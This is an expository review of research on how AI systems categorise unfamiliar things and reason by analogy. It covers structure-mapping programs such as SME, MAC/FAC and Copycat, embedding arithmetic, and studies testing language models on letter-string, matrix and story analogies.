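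Prompting a model to ask more questions doesn't necessarily help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either did so on every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to choose its questions matched GPT-5's results on programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But a system probably has to keep asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of times they ask for help grows in proportion to time.

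### Keeping several readings of a category

Another way to find a good question is to keep more than one interpretation of a category. If the earlier park examples leave out the blue object with a motor, they fit both "motors are banned" and "red things are banned". Ordinary training settles on one of these rules, or some mixture, without any signal that it has done so. The two rules classify the missing object differently, so that is the object to ask about.

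*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee and colleagues, turns this into a method with two stages. The first stage trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but make predictions that are as independent as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. In the second, a person labels a few of the new examples, and the system keeps the classifier that best matches those labels. Lee and colleagues found that the method worked substantially better than earlier ones when the training labels left the intended category unclear.

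A system could also keep all the classifiers and consult a person whenever they disagree. This would catch some confident mistakes that a single classifier's probabilities do not reveal, such as that of a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. But somebody has to collect unlabelled examples in which features that occurred together in training appear separately, and the method fails when every classifier misses the same thing. If none of them has learned that a pedestal matters, for example, they will all agree about the memorial truck and the system will not consult anyone.

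### Forming a new category

If similar unfamiliar objects keep turning up, a system may do better to give them their own category. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) defines generalized category discovery as a task in which a program gets a small labelled set of known categories and a large unlabelled set that mixes known and new ones. The program has to recognise the known categories and sort the rest into new groups. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) uses the term novel category discovery for an easier version, in which the unlabelled set contains only new categories.

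Many of these programs learn an embedding in which members of a known category lie close together, and then look for other clusters in it. Anderson's model of human categorisation could create a new cluster for a single unfamiliar item, but these programs generally need a collection of items. They are therefore little help with the first example of a new category, such as the first delivery robot a system encounters.

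The resulting groups have no names. In *GLEAN*, Zou, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe each group and match doubtful items to the descriptions. Deciding how finely to divide things is harder. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) observes that the field has never settled what a category is, which matters when the new categories are broader or narrower than the old ones. Delivery robots and robot lawnmowers might belong in one group or two, depending on whether a park keeper wants to protect the paths or the grass. Even if a system grouped delivery robots perfectly, the keeper would still have to decide whether to let them in.

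## How do analogy programs match a new situation to a known one?

Analogy programs look for relations that two situations share. Suppose a council that bans bicycles from a footpath is deciding whether to allow delivery robots there. A robot doesn't look much like a bicycle, but both can travel faster than people on foot and might hit them.

### Relations before appearances

Many analogy programs draw on a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Her paper *Structure-Mapping* (1983) describes an analogy as a mapping from a familiar situation, the base, to a new one, the target. The theory distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the robot is white"), from relations, which connect two or more things ("the robot is faster than the pedestrian"). People interpreting an analogy match the relations and mostly ignore the attributes.

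A mapping also has to be one-to-one, so each thing in the base corresponds to at most one thing in the target. And if two relations correspond, the things they connect must correspond too, in the same order. Gentner calls this parallel connectivity, and Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write it as

Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂

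Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both requirements with an example in which a dog, Fido, chases Fluffy, and Fluffy then chases Squeaky. Matching the two chases pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. Fluffy can't also be paired with itself, because it is chased in the first event and does the chasing in the second.

Several mappings may satisfy these requirements. According to Gentner's principle of systematicity, people then prefer the mapping whose relations form a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as "causes", which link one relation to another. Two matching facts count for more if one causes the other in both situations than if they are unrelated. In experiments, adults judged analogies to be sounder when the base and target shared such a system.

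### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program, known as SME. Its input is a list of facts written as predicates, with the name of a relation followed by the things it connects. A description of the bicycle on the footpath might be:

- REASON(CAUSE(FASTER(bicycle, walker), ENDANGERS(bicycle, walker)), BANNED(bicycle))

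In words, the bicycle endangers the walker because it is faster, and this is the reason for the ban. The description of the robot doesn't mention a ban, but it has an extra fact about cars:

- CAUSE(FASTER(robot, pedestrian), ENDANGERS(robot, pedestrian))
- FASTER(car, robot)

SME starts by pairing each statement about the known situation with every statement about the new one that has the same predicate, without checking whether the pairs are compatible. FASTER(bicycle, walker) therefore matches both FASTER(robot, pedestrian) and FASTER(car, robot). The program then pairs the things in corresponding positions, so the first match pairs the bicycle with the robot, and the second pairs it with the car.

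Next, SME combines the pairs into the largest clusters that satisfy the one-to-one and parallel connectivity requirements. One cluster contains the matches for CAUSE, FASTER and ENDANGERS, and pairs the bicycle with the robot and the walker with the pedestrian. The other contains only the second FASTER match, and pairs the bicycle with the car and the walker with the robot. SME can't merge the two clusters, because the bicycle would then correspond to both the robot and the car.

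SME scores the clusters by giving each match between identical predicates 0.5 and passing 80% of a match's score down to the matches directly below it. It combines two amounts of support, a and b, as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These rules make SME favour systematic matches, though the 1989 program also has others.

| Match in the first cluster | Support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSE with CAUSE | 0.5 | 0.500 |
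| FASTER with FASTER | 0.5, and 0.4 from CAUSE | 0.700 |
| ENDANGERS with ENDANGERS | 0.5, and 0.4 from CAUSE | 0.700 |
| Bicycle with robot | 0.56 from each of FASTER and ENDANGERS | 0.806 |
| Walker with pedestrian | 0.56 from each of FASTER and ENDANGERS | 0.806 |

The first cluster's total is 3.51. The rival cluster gets 0.5 for FASTER and 0.4 for each of its two pairs of things, for a total of 1.3. The first cluster scores higher because it contains more matches and because CAUSE raises the score of everything below it.

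SME also looks for facts in the base that are connected to the matched part but missing from the target. It copies them to the target, replacing each thing from the base with its counterpart. The result, called a candidate inference, is REASON(CAUSE(FASTER(robot, pedestrian), ENDANGERS(robot, pedestrian)), BANNED(robot)). This means that the council should ban the robot for the same reason it banned the bicycle.

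This is only a guess, and other programs or people have to test it. The losing cluster also produces an inference, that cars endanger robots and the council should ban the cars. SME can't filter out this silly inference, because it uses only the form of the descriptions and has no information about what "endangers" means. Even the winning cluster's inference could be wrong if, say, the robot stops whenever someone comes near.

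Falkenhainer and colleagues' example explains heat flow by comparing it to water flow. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher, and heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The mapping that pairs pressure with temperature scored 6.99, and it suggested that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. A mapping based on the beaker's larger diameter scored 3.94, and one that paired water with coffee because both are liquids with a flat top scored 2.44.

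The 1989 version of SME built every consistent mapping, and in the worst case its work grew with the factorial of the number of facts. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes a newer version that starts with the highest-scoring cluster and adds any others that fit. It returns at most three mappings, and its running time grows no faster than n² log n for n items.

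Requiring predicates to be identical is demanding, because one person may write "endangers" where another writes "threatens". SME has always let different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, match each other when the match supports a larger structure. It can also match two different relations if both are kinds of the same slightly more general relation. In Gentner and Forbus's example, Fido racing after Fluffy and Mary repeatedly texting Fred could both count as pursuing.

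### Remembering the right case

SME compares only the situations it is given, so somebody first has to think of the bicycle as something to compare the robots with. A council that thought of mobility scooters instead might conclude that it should let the robots in. Choosing a case from memory is a separate problem, and fully comparing the new situation with thousands of stored ones would take a long time.

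The program MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen") first runs a quick filter over its stored descriptions. It reduces each one to a list of how often each predicate occurs, as a share of the total, and does the same for the new situation. It then scores each stored description by multiplying its list with the new situation's list item by item and adding up the results. SME compares the new situation with only the highest-scoring descriptions, three at most.

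In the robot's description, half of the predicates are FASTER, a quarter are CAUSE and a quarter are ENDANGERS. The bicycle's description has five predicates that occur once each, so it scores 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.2. Suppose the memory also holds the result of a race in which Ann was faster than Beth and Beth was faster than Cath. All of its predicates are FASTER, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the bicycle's score.

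The second stage corrects this if both cases reach it. SME can match the three runners with the car, the robot and the pedestrian, but nothing connects the two facts about speed. Under the same scoring rules as before, the race scores 2.44 and the bicycle 3.51. But in a large memory, enough races and other lists of speeds could keep the bicycle out of the top three, so SME would never score it.

People's memories seem to have a similar weakness. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that people often fail to think of an analogous case even when tests show they remember it, and that they tend to recall cases with similar surface features. They are better at judging a case once they have recalled it. Forbus and colleagues note that people often reject a case they have recalled when it doesn't share a structure with the new situation. MAC/FAC reproduces this pattern with a first stage that responds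 mostly to content and a second that responds to structure. Gentner acknowledges that researchers have since disputed the findings about recall.

If the findings are right, people are most likely to miss a useful precedent when it looks unlike the new thing. A delivery robot may well remind someone of a picnic cooler, but that comparison doesn't help the council.

### Who writes the description?

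A weakness of the robot example is that whoever described the robot had already written that its speed endangers pedestrians, which is most of the argument for a ban. Without CAUSE and ENDANGERS, the robot's description would contain only two facts about speed. The bicycle would then match the robot and the car equally well, at 1.3 each, and SME's scores would give no reason to ban robots rather than cars.

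Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected more generally that researchers who write the descriptions by hand have already done the difficult part, which is selecting the relevant facts from everything someone might notice. They also rejected the defence that a separate "representation module" would one day supply the descriptions, because they thought perception couldn't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. Hofstadter later complained that another group had shrunk each real situation to a "tiny, frozen caricature of itself".

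Their alternative was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, for example, what should iijjkk change to? Changing only the last letter gives iijjkl. Most people would probably prefer iijjll. To get that answer, they have to see iijjkk as three pairs, to match the three letters of abc.

Copycat starts with little more than the letters and builds its description while it looks for a match. Leigh Bureau's *Analogy-Making as Perception*, a summary of Mitchell's book on the program, describes many small processes that run in parallel and partly at random. Some might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, while others tentatively match a group in one string to a letter in another. The final description of a string therefore depends on the strings it is compared with.

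Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that SME's inputs usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program has to select the best interpretation from many possible ones. Some of its inputs were also far larger than Copycat's. In several projects, other programs produced the descriptions, and SME processed them in exactly the same way as hand-written ones.

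They agreed that building a description and matching it influence each other, but they did not agree that the two are inseparable. Their example was Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that learns physical theories by analogy with examples it already understands. Given the changes in temperature when a hot brick is put into cold water, Phineas alternates between two steps. It uses SME to match the new behaviour to a known one, and it analyses the result, which can add to the description. Researchers can therefore study matching by itself and still connect it to the rest of the system.

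The reply shows that a matching program doesn't need hand-written inputs, and later work supports this. Gentner and Forbus report that other systems have produced most of SME's inputs over the past two decades. One of these systems, CogSketch, turns drawings into descriptions such as "above" and "inside". Together, CogSketch and SME scored in the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns.

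Still, the critics had a point about the evidence from hand-written examples. In 2017 Forbus and colleagues warned of "tailorability", the risk that modellers, often unknowingly, choose descriptions that make the program give the answer they want. Copycat doesn't completely avoid this problem either. In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of Hofstadter's book, Burns (1995) raises the possible criticism that the designer writes the program's small processes in advance. Listing everything worth noticing is also much easier for a row of letters than for a robot on a footpath.

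### Analogies as arithmetic

Word embeddings offer a way to solve simple analogies without anyone writing a description. To complete "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program takes the embedding of "king", subtracts that of "man", adds that of "woman" and looks for the nearest word. In general, for A is to B as C is to D, the prediction is

D = B − A + C

If each word's embedding had just two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, man might be at (0, 1), woman at (0, −1) and king at (5, 1). Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (5, −1), which is where "queen" should be. The four words form the corners of a parallelogram. Psychologists proposed this parallelogram model of analogy in 1973, long before modern embeddings.

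Programs find "queen" only because they exclude the three words in the question. In a real embedding, one of those words is often closest to the predicted point. Researchers have also found that the similarities among A, B and C often predict the standard answer, whatever the relation. In 2020, Joshua Peterson and colleagues found that simple similarity rules, such as choosing a word close to C, described the full range of people's own answers better than the parallelogram did.

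In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the fault lay with the theory or with people, who may be bad at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, then recruited 390 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well the models' and humans' answers preserved the original relation.

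Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, though only by 0.08 to 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models suggested "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. But the models' advantage came mainly from the many weak answers among people's less common responses. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people overall.

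The parallelogram was better at predicting which answers people like than which they produce. The models' advantage in ratings was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram more closely than people's did. Answers closer to C didn't increase this advantage, and in some analyses they went with a smaller one. But similarity to C better predicted the full range of answers. When Liu and colleagues ranked 2.2 million words by similarity to C, 84% of people's answers were in the top 0.1%, compared with 78% when ranked by the parallelogram.

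This resembles the finding about memory that similarity influences what comes to mind, while relations matter more when people judge it. But the evidence for the parallelogram is modest. Across individual analogies, the correlation between fit and rating was only about 0.19, so fit accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in ratings. Even the top 0.1% of the vocabulary contains about 2,200 words.

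Liu and colleagues also found little sign that language models solve these problems by computing parallelograms. The models' internal embeddings predicted people's ratings less well than GloVe, an older set of word embeddings.

Even a perfect parallelogram would help the council only a little, because an offset can represent one relation between two words, such as male to female, but the argument about the robot depends on who endangers whom, why, and what follows. Forbus and colleagues argue that a flat list of features, however long, can't represent this kind of relational matching.

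### Letting a language model write the description

Language models can turn ordinary text into structured facts, so they might supply the descriptions that people used to write by hand. Whether they also need a separate program to do the matching is still an open question, according to Gentner and Forbus, who have an interest in the answer as two of SME's creators. (Tests of language models on analogy problems are a subject of their own.)

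Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, built a hybrid called YARN to decide which of several stories is analogous to a given one. A small language model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, first splits each story into short events, such as "Johnny had too many projects". It then describes the events at up to four levels:

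- The conceptual level gives the general meaning, such as "workload".
- The evaluative level classifies the event as a state, action or outcome that is good, bad or neutral for the main character. Having too many projects is a "struggle".
- The narrative level gives the event's place in the story, such as challenge or conclusion.
- The stage level sums up all the events in one part of the story, for example as "work overload".

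A mapping program then aligns the two stories. It takes two events from each story and scores how well they correspond by averaging the similarity of their embeddings:

score = ½ × (similarity of the first events + similarity of the second events)

YARN starts from a high-scoring match and keeps adding the next best one that doesn't break the one-to-one requirement. Khojasteh and colleagues adapted this procedure from FAME, a descendant of SME. Unlike SME, YARN doesn't match relations such as CAUSE directly, but relies on the descriptions to reflect the story's structure.

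They tested YARN on 360 questions with four possible answers and on 1,096 longer problems with two. In the longer problems, a near analogy resembles the original story on the surface and a far analogy doesn't. These are the results with Qwen:

| Method | Four-choice questions | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Language model alone | 37% | 52% | 52% |
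| Language model alone, with written reasoning | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Mapping program on the bare events | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Mapping program with conceptual descriptions | 41% | 67% | 46% |
| Mapping program with conceptual and evaluative descriptions | 46% | 63% | 47% |

The mapping program did much better with more abstract descriptions. Given only bare events, it got 24% of the far analogies right, much worse than guessing, because it kept choosing the story that looked similar. Adding the general meaning of the events nearly doubled that score. With Llama, the hybrid's best score on the four-choice questions was 45%, compared with 28% for the language model alone.

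The hybrid's advantage over language models depends partly on how the models are tested. Those in the table had to explicitly match the extracted events. When Qwen instead worked from the text of the stories and looked for a shared message, it scored 44% on the four-choice questions, almost as much as the hybrid, and up to 88% on the near analogies.

Almost every method still failed on far analogies. The hybrid did not beat guessing on all types of longer problem until the language model reduced each story to a single phrase, which left the mapping program with nothing to align. Both language models are small, so stronger ones might write better descriptions.

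Some of the errors occurred before the mapping began. The language model left out events, described a neighbour who had just graduated as a worker, and added a husband's decision that wasn't in the story. Its descriptions were sometimes too literal or missed the point. It summarised "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", although Lily was using humour to get through a difficulty. It also often misjudged whether something resulted from earlier events, which is a serious fault when an analogy depends on causes.

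The mapping program's similarity measure also caused mistakes. It can give "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" a high score just because both phrases mention hard work. In an early trial, Khojasteh and colleagues replaced this measure with one that checks whether one statement implies or contradicts another. With the new measure, the program got 60% on the hardest type of problem, where only the wrong story looks similar. The best score with conceptual descriptions had been 42%.

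Some of the test questions were also poor measures of analogy. A story about a judge who passes a sentence matches one about a doctor who makes a diagnosis, but their grammar is so similar that a program could pick the right answer without comparing their events. In the longer problems, which are based on proverbs, two stories with opposite events can count as analogous because they have the same moral, which a one-to-one mapping of events can't capture.

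Khojasteh and colleagues could trace these errors because YARN keeps the events, the descriptions and the mapping as separate, readable steps. A council using such a system could check whether the language model had added ENDANGERS to the robot's description, and on what evidence, before considering a ban.

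## Do language models reason by analogy, or only from what is familiar?

A language model that compares a delivery robot to a bicycle may have inferred that both can endanger pedestrians, or it may be repeating a comparison from its training text. The difference matters when an input is new, because a model that can only repeat familiar comparisons won't have one for it. To distinguish reasoning from repetition, researchers give models puzzles with simple rules and material unlikely to appear in their training text.

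### GPT-3 against undergraduates

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some of the problems used letter strings, like those that Copycat solves. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. In harder problems, the solver had to generalise the change, for example to pairs of letters or to a string in reverse order. In one variant, the solver had to change "cold cool warm" in the same way that p q r changes to p q s.

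Other problems were digit matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4 and 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, though the best student got every problem right. It also scored above the average of 57 students on letter strings, mainly because it did better on the simplest ones. GPT-3 and the students tended to make more mistakes on the same kinds of letter string problem, with a correlation of 0.7.

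Webb and colleagues wrote the matrix problems from scratch, so GPT-3 can't simply have memorized the answers. They concluded that an ability to solve new problems by analogy had emerged from training on text. But the alphabet and the order of the digits are among the most familiar sequences, and a model might solve problems that use them without having a general concept of "next".

### Changing the alphabet

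Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the alphabet used in the problems while keeping the rules the same. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each problem.

On the simplest problems, people got 75% right on average across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder problems, partly because people did badly on those too. On problems that combined three generalisations, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

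In the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position. People's accuracy went from 72% to 77%, but GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%, even though it correctly identified the blank's position in all nine trials. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on people's or GPT-4's accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not always the problem. A model trained to predict what comes next may be better at filling a gap at the end than one elsewhere.

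They also gave GPT-4 and 240 people 18 story problems from Gentner's research, in which the solver picks the better analogy from two stories. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. GPT-4 still scored higher overall, at 86%.

A model can therefore be more accurate than people on average and still be influenced by irrelevant details. This is a particular problem in borderline cases, where consistency is one of the few things anyone can check. For example, a refund chatbot shouldn't classify a cracked screen as "damage in transit" just because that option came first.

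### Was counting the obstacle?

Damian Hodel and Jevin West had also found that GPT-3 did poorly with a scrambled alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to them and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that these problems require finding a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting, so a model could fail even if it was good at analogy.

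One of their problems uses this alphabet:

| Position | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1st to 9th | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10th to 18th | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19th to 26th | u o p d i c s e |

If q a h v changes to q a h m, what should k w b f change to?

1. The first three letters of q a h v stay the same, and v becomes m.
2. In this alphabet v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter has moved forward two places, skipping g.
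3. The last letter of k w b f is f, which is 7th. Two places further on, skipping z, is t.
4. The answer is k w b t.

A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet at the third step would answer k w b h. One who copied the change literally, making the last letter m, would answer k w b m.

Webb and colleagues gave such problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote short programs to look up the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people. It got 40 of 60 problems right when the letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart. It did nearly the same with a second scrambled alphabet, which Webb and colleagues had made up, so it probably hadn't memorised the problems.

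Many of GPT-4's mistakes were also reasonable. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect here and gives a different answer for the next string. About 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

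Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, because a solver can see that t should become n in this alphabet just by looking at which letter comes next, without knowing that t is 9th. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was always right, and when they asked for the previous letter, it was right at least 97% of the time. They also thought converting letters to numbers defeated the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had meant to be free of arithmetic.

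Another weakness of the experiment is that Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning rather than better counting. Counting also can't explain the drops in GPT-4's scores that Lewis and Mitchell found when the blank moved or the correct story came second. Still, the reply shows that GPT-4 was better at these analogies than its first scores suggested.

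### Children and secret codes

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave easier letter-string problems to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four language models from 2024. The people and models attempted five problems in the ordinary alphabet, then the same kinds of problem with Greek letters and with a list of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a "secret code".

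| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did better than the children, or about as well, with Greek letters, but all four did worse with symbols. The models had no trouble with rules about repeating a letter in any alphabet, since these don't depend on the alphabet's order. They struggled with rules such as "go back one" and "go forward two".

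Not knowing the symbols' order explains only part of the models' difficulty with them. Claude 3.5 could name a symbol's neighbours about as well as a letter's, but it did worse on the symbol analogies. Between 5% and 21% of the models' answers copied the change literally, a mistake neither the adults nor the children made.

The researchers limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room to work through a problem in writing. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models could do without written reasoning, but weaker evidence of what they could do with it.

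### The same puzzles in late 2026

Some newer models now do better than people on problems that use the scrambled alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on 600 problems with letters one place apart and 600 with letters two places apart.

| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
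| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the harder set in the study by Webb and colleagues. People can do better than that, since the score comes from 97 online volunteers who earned three dollars for up to ten minutes' work. Still, GPT-5.4 made mistakes on fewer than 3% of these problems, which a model that relied on the ordinary order of the alphabet could not do.

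GPT-5.4 could have solved these problems if it had already seen the answers. Long and colleagues used the benchmark from Webb and colleagues, with one fixed alphabet, and Hodel and West had put problems of this kind online in 2023. Testing the model on a new alphabet would have easily ruled this out. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4's score on the easier set rose from 89.3% to 99.2% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. More reasoning is less likely to help a model that remembers the answer than one that has to work it out.

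The weaker models' scores may be slightly too low. Many of their errors came from problems that require correcting one out-of-place letter. On the harder set, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. In the earlier study, GPT-4 got none of its 20 problems of this type right, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some of the new errors may be equally defensible.

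### Looking inside the models

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as they completed phrases such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They excluded phrases for which a model didn't know the facts, and those it could complete without the first pair. The remaining phrases tested whether the model could use the relation in the first pair, in this case between a book and its author.

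The researchers first blocked the end of the phrase from drawing information from particular words. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers changed many answers, while blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference. By those layers, the model seemed to have stored the information it needed about the first pair at "Jane Austen".

Next, they used a method that gets a model to describe one of its own internal representations. The representation at "Jane Austen" contained facts about the writer whether or not the model answered correctly, but the relation "author of" appeared much less often when it answered wrongly.

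Lee and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked in another problem, such as a different book and its author, corrected between 32% and 38% of them, depending on the model. For those that were still wrong, they copied the internal representation of the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of the word "as", which links the two pairs. This corrected another 26% to 38%.

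These models sometimes failed to find the relation, and sometimes failed to apply it to the new item even when given a good example. Psychologists have found that people mostly have trouble finding the relation and can apply it fairly easily. Lee and colleagues probably overstate the success of the second repair, because they reported whichever combination of layers worked best.

They also gave similar models a story and asked which of two others was analogous to it, where one shared its structure and the other its vocabulary. The researchers then counted the pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match in the model's internal representations. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". The analogous story usually had more of these matches when the model chose correctly, and the story with similar vocabulary tended to have more when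 it chose wrongly.

This looks rather like the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory, which nobody had built into the models. But the evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't change the matches to see whether the answers changed too.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, looked for information that models contain but don't use. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal representations of Llama models and compared the probes' results with the models' own answers. One task was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. On a scale where 1 means ranking every parallel phrase above every other phrase, a probe scored 0.93 and the model scored 0.18.

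The paper's title comes from this gap, but the gap may have little to do with analogy. Parallel phrases in a sermon are usually close together, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The probe may have used much the same clue. The models didn't have that clue when they answered, because the researchers had shuffled the phrases.

In the other, more informative task, the models had to identify which stories illustrate the same proverb, such as one about an entrepreneur and one about a village presenter who both grow stronger through hardship. Probes and answers both scored about 0.35 for the Llama models, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82, so the small models' difficulty with such stories is not a limit on language models in general.

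### Which features matter?

To categorize something new, a model has to decide which of its features are relevant. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this by mixing words with symbols. In one problem, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to find the symbols for "oval". The answer is c c, because an oval is a stretched circle, just as a rectangle is a stretched square.

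GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B did not do significantly worse than students on the basic version of the task. Adding an irrelevant line, such as one pairing "pillow" with A P, lowered both the models' and the students' scores by about 25 percentage points. Reordering the lines lowered the models' scores but not the students'.

The biggest difference appeared when the words were unrelated to each other, as with "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug". The sensible response is to ignore the words and continue the pattern of symbols. People's scores fell by about 15 points compared with the basic version, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. When the researchers removed the words, GPT-4 got about 90% right and Claude 3 about 80%, so the models could complete the pattern but didn't recognise that the words were useless. The result for people is less certain because only 14 of them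 did the versions with unrelated words.

Misleading words also affected people, who did much worse when the first three words formed a sensible pattern and only the last was unrelated, presumably because the words had been useful until then. The memorial truck could mislead someone in the same way, since wheels and a motor usually indicate a vehicle.

In a second experiment, solvers had to discover which properties of the words mattered. "Horse" went with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and the asterisk means a mammal, so "human" should get two asterisks. Legs and mammals don't appear in the problem, and a solver could just as well start with size, diet or whether people keep the animal.

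Claude 3 did about as well as people on all four types of problem in this experiment. GPT-4 beat people, by about 70% to 40%, on one type that combined two properties, such as a relative's sex and generation. But GPT-4 did badly when it had to match the number of symbols to the number of something else, such as legs. This result gives some independent support to Webb and colleagues' argument about counting.

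This is better evidence about categories than the letter strings, because the solver has to select the relevant features from everything they know about a horse. But the examples still determine the answer. With enough animals on the list, anyone can check whether legs and being a mammal explain all of them. A delivery robot has no such list until somebody has decided some cases.

### Accepting a poor analogy

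Most tests supply one comparison and ask the solver to complete it. Outside a test, people have to choose among several, and a tempting one may be wrong. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* gives the example of a drone maker that may charge customers by the flying hour. Rolls-Royce, which has kept ownership of jet engines and charged airlines for the hours they use them, is a better comparison than the more obvious one, razors and blades. In both the razor and drone businesses, a durable product brings in regular payments, but razor companies make their profit on the blades, while spare parts would be a cost to the drone maker.

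In the study, 199 people and eight language models received two stories and two business problems, and had to work out which story, if either, helped with which problem. Some got a hint that an analogy might be useful, but weren't told which one. The researchers measured recall, the share of good matches that a group found, and precision, the share of the matches it used that were good.

With the hint, people's recall was only 0.20 to 0.40, but their precision was 0.70 to 0.75. The models found nearly all the good matches. Without a hint, the models generally had lower precision than people, so they accepted more poor analogies for each good one. Reasoning models came close to human precision with the hint, and solved 60% to 80% of the problems, compared with 10% to 30% for people.

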